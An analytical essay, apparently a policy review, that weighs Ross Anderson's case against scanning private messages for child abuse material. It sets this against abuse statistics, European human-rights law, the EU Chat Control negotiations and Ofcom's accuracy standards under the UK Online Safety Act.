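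The law makes it risky for Alice to ask for help. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, making an indecent image of anyone under 18, including oneself, is a strict liability offence, so intent doesn't matter. If Alice reports Bob, she admits to making the video. Her school and her parents may not lawfully hold a copy, even as evidence. Her friends may also have committed offences by having the video and not going straight to the police. The NCA keeps its reports indefinitely, and these could later prevent the friends from getting jobs with vulnerable people. Anderson concluded that Alice might sensibly decide to say nothing.

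In practice, prosecution is unlikely. In 2024/25 police closed 28% of investigations into child abuse images as not in the public interest, under a code called Outcome 21. Anderson answered that nobody can promise Alice she won't be prosecuted, least of all once the video has spread. Since January 2024 it has been an offence in its own right to share an intimate picture without consent or to threaten to, which gives police a clearer charge against Bob but does not remove Alice's fear of incriminating herself.

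A company that finds an indecent image of a child normally closes the account. After that, only the police can get the record of who sent what to whom, and they investigate only the most serious cases. If classifiers used for scanning began to pick up pictures that teenagers send each other, many more teenagers could lose their accounts, and their teachers would lose the evidence needed to deal with someone like Bob. Scanning therefore conflicts with local protection, although a government could ease the conflict by changing the rules on closing accounts.

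### What Anderson would do instead

Anderson sorted his remedies by how early they act. The earliest is to reduce the number of families in poverty, for instance by raising child benefit. The next are to provide more social workers for children and sex education that teaches pupils to recognise and resist predatory behaviour. The last remedies apply after an offence. He wanted police to take reports of violence against women and children more seriously, and the state to do more to rehabilitate offenders.

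Anderson wanted platforms to have a duty to answer complaints quickly and to face fines "large enough to hurt" if they fail to take illegal material down. He noted that companies already respond promptly to copyright lawyers because ignoring them is expensive. He also wanted to amend the 1978 Act so that image offences require intent, as most crimes do. Until then, he argued, prosecutors should protect teachers and social workers who handle such images in good faith, as they already protect the Internet Watch Foundation.

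Anderson offered little evidence that these measures would reduce sexual abuse, and later evidence is mixed. Karsna and Cain found that reported abuse did not vary significantly with household income and differed little between poor and rich areas. The survey measured income in adulthood, so it cannot rule out an effect of childhood poverty, but it does not support child benefit as a way to prevent sexual abuse. The evidence on neglect is much stronger. Of the adults who had been neglected as children, 34% also reported sexual abuse, compared with 7% of the others. The survey does not show which came first or whether one caused the other, but the link suggests that social workers should look for sexual abuse among neglected children.

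Social workers currently find few of the victims. Karsna and Cain estimate that at least 500,000 children a year in England and Wales suffer sexual abuse with physical contact. In 2024/25, social workers in England recorded concerns about sexual abuse or exploitation in 43,890 assessments, the fewest in a decade, and only 2,190 children went onto a protection plan for sexual abuse. Some social workers said that colleagues record abuse only when a child discloses it. Hiring more social workers who wait for a child to disclose abuse would achieve little, so Anderson's remedy depends on training as much as on hiring.

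There is slight evidence that better local policing works. Charges for child sexual abuse reached a record 14,042 in 2024/25, and 10% fewer cases were closed for lack of evidence. Karsna and Cain think that a national effort to improve investigations of rape and other serious sexual offences against adults may have helped in some forces. The figures also support Anderson's complaint about priorities, since about a third of grooming cases ended in a charge but only 10–16% of child rape cases did. The officials could answer that grooming cases lead to charges more often because messages make good evidence. That is probably true, but police can often read those messages on the child's own phone, with the child's help.

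### Victims who do not report

Much of Anderson's programme depends on people speaking up about abuse, but the officials doubted that victims would. Anderson countered with research by Wendy Walsh and Dafna Tener in which half of the victims of serious sextortion tried to report it to the platform and 89% told friends or family. He also noted that the organisations handling abuse material regard reports from the public as the main way to find new images.

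The Crime Survey supports the officials. Among people who had suffered sexual abuse as children, 71% of men and 53% of women told nobody at the time, and only 4% of men and 9% of women told the police. The usual reason for not telling anyone was embarrassment or shame. Both sets of figures can be right, because a teenager whose blackmailer is a stranger online has more reason to complain to a platform than a child whose abuser is at home. Even on Anderson's figures, half of the victims of serious sextortion did not try to report it to the platform.

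Scanning would reach some of these silent victims, but only where the abuse leaves traces in messages or images. Neither a scanner nor a report button helps a child whose stepfather abuses her and never records it. She depends on an adult noticing, but only 6% of survivors said that anyone in an official position had found out without the survivor disclosing it. Anderson's case for local protection is hard to rebut for abuse of this kind.

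A government could pay for social workers and also require scanning. Levy and Robinson wrote that child sexual abuse needs "an all-of-society response", so Anderson was unfair to suggest a choice between software and people. His better point was that scanning could compete with social work for money and attention. Tracing suspects from automatic reports already occupied 200 NCA staff, and he feared that officials would prefer working at a screen to working with desperate families. That is a risk, but a government that funded both properly would avoid it.

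Landau offers a more practical way to choose. Drawing on a 2022 report by Laura Draper, she separates the sharing of abuse images, pictures that children take of themselves, trafficking and live-streamed abuse, and argues that each needs its own response. Warnings about the legal consequences might deter people who share an image in anger or as a joke. A child whose picture has spread further than she meant needs an easy way to report it, which also lets investigators start early. People who sell live-streamed abuse have to advertise, and police can follow the advertisements. None of this requires access to encrypted messages. The officials had also matched remedies to harms, so the remaining disagreement is about cases where the child does not report and there is no other trail, which Landau's examples do not cover.

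Ramokapane and colleagues have since taken a position close to Anderson's. They argue that bans, monitoring and scanning all treat the child as a risk to manage, and that companies should design services for children from the start. They offer a proposal and a research agenda but, like Anderson, have no results yet to show that their approach protects children better.

### The parallel with terrorism

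Anderson made a similar case about terrorism, the British bill's other target. He cited the writer Joan Smith, who studied terrorist murders in Europe since 2001 and many American mass shootings, and found that in the great majority of cases the killer had first attacked a female relative. If two hundred young men gather around an extremist preacher, Anderson wrote, the one to watch is the man who beat up his sister rather than the man who downloaded a bomb-making manual. Local police are more likely than a central agency to know who that is.

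Anderson's own argument about rare crimes applies here too. Even if nearly every terrorist has attacked a woman in his family, very few men who do so become terrorists, and police who treated them all as suspected terrorists would be wrong almost every time. That mistake would do much less harm than a false alarm from a scanner, because a man who beats his sister has already committed a crime that deserves police attention, while someone who has only read a manual may have harmed nobody.

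## Whether scanning everyone is lawful, and what the EU and UK have decided

Scanning everyone's messages means searching people whom nobody suspects, and Anderson thought this was enough to make it unlawful. A report that a man has beaten his sister, by contrast, gives the police a reason to suspect him. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A government may limit that right only in accordance with law, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg both apply such rules, but only the Strasbourg court kept its jurisdiction over Britain after Brexit. Anderson wrote that the European courts had repeatedly struck down surveillance of everyone without warrant or suspicion.

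That summary overstates the position of the European Court of Human Rights. In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom (2021), the court found that Britain's bulk interception violated the Convention because it lacked safeguards such as independent authorisation, but it accepted that states may in principle intercept communications in bulk to find threats to their security. The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about crime. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), it ruled that governments may make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data only when national security is under serious threat, and not to fight crime, however serious. Anderson's argument therefore has firmer support in EU law than in the Convention.

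### Known images and text

Anderson distinguished scanning for confirmed abuse images from scanning for grooming. When software looks only for confirmed images, a government can at least argue that it is pursuing a particular crime. A grooming detector has no such target, and moderators must read private conversations to check what it flags. He called this "full-blown bulk intercept and mass surveillance".

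Anderson did not concede that image matching is lawful. He suspected that intelligence agencies liked it because it offers just enough of a target to justify searching everyone's content. He also thought it failed the test of necessity, because the aim is to reduce sexual violence against minors, and most of that violence starts offline with people the child knows. But a court could find the search necessary if reports of known images lead police to many men who are abusing children, and the British figures do not show how often that happens.

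Since Anderson wrote his paper, a court and a group of government lawyers have moved closer to his position. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), a Telegram user challenged a Russian law that required the messenger to help the security services decrypt messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that the requirement was disproportionate for end-to-end encrypted messages, because Telegram could comply only by weakening encryption for all its users. The judgment does not settle whether client-side scanning is lawful, since that scanning happens on the phone and leaves the encryption intact. Opponents can reply that the software would still affect every user, suspected or not.

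In a leaked opinion from April 2023, the EU Council's legal service warned that the proposed orders would lead to general and indiscriminate screening of private communications, including those of people with no link to any crime. The opinion is not binding, but it came from the lawyers who advise the member states' governments. Its objection also applies to matching images against a list of known abuse images, because the list limits what the software looks for but not whose messages it searches.

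### The "social contract"

The two officials, Levy and Robinson, had considered privacy in terms of what users expect, writing that the "social contract" between a service and its users is about more than access to content. They cited a September 2021 survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries by ECPAT, a network of groups against the sexual exploitation of children. More than 75% thought that detecting child sexual abuse on a platform was at least as important as personal privacy.

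Anderson called this use of the phrase "disturbing". He wrote that a social contract involves all of society, not just a company and its users, and that the relevant part of it is the European Convention. He argued that people don't lose their rights because a poll goes against them, and compared the officials' reasoning with the arguments for torturing terrorism suspects after 2001.

The comparison with torture is weak because the ban on torture is absolute, while privacy may give way to a proportionate measure, as Anderson noted. A court must therefore weigh the benefit to children. He was right about the poll, though. The 75% includes people who rate privacy and detection as equally important, and the figure does not show whether they would accept a scanner on their own phone or the risk of a false accusation. The officials themselves wrote that the social risks of client-side scanning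 deserve "democratic, informed debate".

### Would the powers spread?

Anderson expected governments to extend powers granted for child protection to other purposes, a process known as function creep. He recalled that governments had justified limits on encryption as a way to protect children in the 1990s, to fight terrorism after 2001, and then to protect children again. An EU document that leaked in 2020 showed that abuse images would be the first argument for scanning, though terrorism also came up in the internal discussion. The British bill named terrorism from the start. Anderson thought a search for "extremism" could become a search for almost anything the government of the day disliked. He said Britain's counter-radicalisation programme, Prevent, had already expanded from violent extremism to extremism of every kind.

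Levy and Robinson accepted part of this. They described the risk of "mission creep", in which a regulator with wider duties might use the image list, legally but covertly, to find terrorist pictures. But they said they knew of no law that would let an oppressive government force NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation to add an image. They also pointed out that the makers of operating systems and antivirus software already have deeper access to people's devices than a messaging app would, and that the industry manages the risk of interference there.

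These answers, like the published fingerprint of the list, address secret misuse but don't stop a parliament from openly adding terrorism to the law. A parliament could require scanning for terrorist material even if it had never allowed scanning for child abuse, but doing so would be cheaper and easier once the software was on every phone.

### The EU gives up compulsory scanning

The European Commission's May 2022 proposal would have let authorities order the scanning of even end-to-end encrypted messages on the user's device. Parliament rejected this in 2023, and the member states did too after years of negotiation, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Parliament's position still allowed scanning orders, but only as a last resort, for a limited time, and if a judicial authority approved each one.

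The Council, where the governments negotiate, agreed on its own position on 26 November 2025, which dropped compulsory scanning. Critics quoted by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* expected the pressure to scan to return indirectly, because the text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned "voluntarily".

Meanwhile, companies had been scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation, an exception to EU rules on the confidentiality of communications. The regulation lapsed in April 2026, and the EU brought it back in July, again for unencrypted messages only, as n-tv reported in *Meta & Co. dürfen in der EU bald wieder private Chats durchsuchen* (2026). The new version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, is valid until 3 April 2028. According to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), Google, LinkedIn,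 Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan voluntarily.

Dropping compulsory scanning met Anderson's objection to forcing scanners into encrypted apps, but not his objection to searching people without suspicion, since a company that scans by choice still searches all its users. Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, made a similar point to Reuter's readers: mass surveillance is still incompatible with the rule of law when providers do it voluntarily. Voluntary scanning does differ in that a user can move to a service that does not scan. But the companies still need the EU's permission, and a court can examine whether the EU was entitled to give it.

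### What the negotiators still dispute

The permanent law, the CSA Regulation, is now in trilogue, the talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission merge their versions. In June, Meister (2026) summed up the main dispute in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* as whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan suspects when ordered to. A sixth round of political talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats (*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026).

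A diplomatic cable of 18 November from Germany's mission to the EU, which leaked, sets out the positions in more detail. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarises it, and together with the other reports it gives this picture:

| Question | Member states' governments | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the scanning? | The company, voluntarily | The authorities, by an order to the company |
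| Whose messages? | Any user's | Those of specific users |
| Does a judge approve it first? | No | Yes |
| What may the software look for? | Known images; several governments add new images, and at least nine add new images and grooming | Known images only |

The two sides are firmer on some points than on others. A Council record from July suggests that Parliament could accept orders alongside voluntary searches if the scanning targets specific people. Some governments want to search only for known images, while France and Hungary insist on covering grooming too. The Commission's representative argued for legal certainty, saying that doubts about the law keep some providers from searching at scale across the EU.

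Parliament's terms would meet most of Anderson's legal objection, since they require a suspect, a judge's approval and a confirmed image. They would also avoid the error-prone detectors for new images and grooming. But they would do little for the children the officials were most worried about. A judge can approve a search only if somebody already suspects the user, and in a grooming case that suspicion often depends on a report from the child, who may never make one. The governments' widest version would reach some of those children, but it would require scanning the text of people who aren't suspected of anything, which Anderson thought least defensible.

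Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that Parliament was refusing to give way because any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. According to the cable, Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, considered bypassing such negotiators and approaching the leaders of their political groups. The French outlet Contexte reported that Ireland denied contacting those leaders.

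By June the three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content, which France presented as a concession to Parliament. But on 1 December Contexte published a leaked Irish text that, the German Bar Association warns, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Companies could then scan messages on the device before encryption. This would not restore the compulsory scanning proposed in 2022, but it would reopen the question of scanning encrypted messages, which Anderson's critics and supporters had thought closed.

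The same leak revived the idea of combining permanent voluntary scanning with wider orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft, whom Anderson had thanked for comments on his paper, called this "ridiculous". He told Reuter that doing both is no compromise if the choice is between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter urging the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The Internet Watch Foundation, by contrast, told the Irish government that children's safety online was at risk unless the negotiators agreed "without delay", as O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate.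 Reuter reported no result that afternoon and described a deal at the next session, on 8 December, as far from certain. If the talks fail, companies can continue scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until April 2028.

### Britain's power to require scanning

Britain kept the compulsory power that the EU gave up. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom send a company a "Technology Notice" requiring it to use accredited technology against child abuse content, whether users share it publicly or privately. A notice can instead require the company to make its best efforts to develop or find suitable technology. For terrorism content, a notice can cover only what users share publicly. This limit partly addresses Anderson's fear that such powers will spread, though a later parliament could remove it.

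The power covers private messages, with no exception for encrypted services. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) objects that the government has admitted the required technology does not yet exist. The Act also requires Ofcom to consider a notice necessary and proportionate before issuing it, which is the legal test Anderson applied. However, a regulator rather than a judge makes that decision, and the notice is addressed to a whole service instead of a suspect.

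The accreditation system has taken three years to build. Ofcom (2026) told Parliament in February that its work in 2025 had been preparatory. In May it published guidance on notices and advised the government on accuracy standards. It chose an audit of developers' evidence and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom or its appointee could not begin accrediting tools until the government published the standards on 4 September, on the page *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

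Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) explains how the audit would work. Developers answer questions about performance, fairness, robustness and maintenance. An assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. A tool must earn at least 80% of the points for its performance measurements, at least 40% for every other objective, and at least 60% for each of the four areas and overall. If there were five questions on performance measurements, a tool with four full marks and one partial mark would score 84% and meet the 80% threshold, but a tool with three full and two partial marks would score 68% and fail.

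Developers must measure the false-positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. Tools earn points for good evidence about their accuracy, so a thoroughly documented tool might still be accredited with a false-positive rate far above 0.001%, the most Anderson thought an effective filter could have. Ofcom could refuse to require such a tool, because accreditation does not by itself make a notice proportionate. The draft therefore leaves Ofcom to judge in each case how many errors are acceptable.

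Anderson's complaint about secret training data also still partly applies. Ofcom checks whether the data represent the harm and whether the tool resists manipulation. The reasons for the tool's decisions must be clear to Ofcom and the companies that would use it, but the public gets no such assurance. If developers built a tool without access to the training data, they can have certain questions left out of the score, provided Ofcom accepts their explanation. This is practical, because few people may lawfully handle abuse images, but it weakens the audit in the area outsiders are least able to check.

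### Nudity detection on children's phones

In December 2025 the British government also took up an idea close to one in the officials' design. In its strategy on violence against women and girls, it said it aimed to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view nude images, with the help of nudity detection on their devices.

A filter that blocks a picture and reports nothing avoids much of Anderson's legal objection, because no company or official learns what is on the phone. A false alarm would block a harmless photograph, but it wouldn't close the child's account or bring the police. In Anderson's example of two teenagers, the filter might also have stopped Alice's video before Bob could share it. But it goes further than the user-controlled alarm that Anderson thought might be lawful, because a child could not overrule it. The phone must also determine whether its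 user is a child, so adults might have to prove their age to switch the filter off. A later government could also require the software to report the pictures it blocks.
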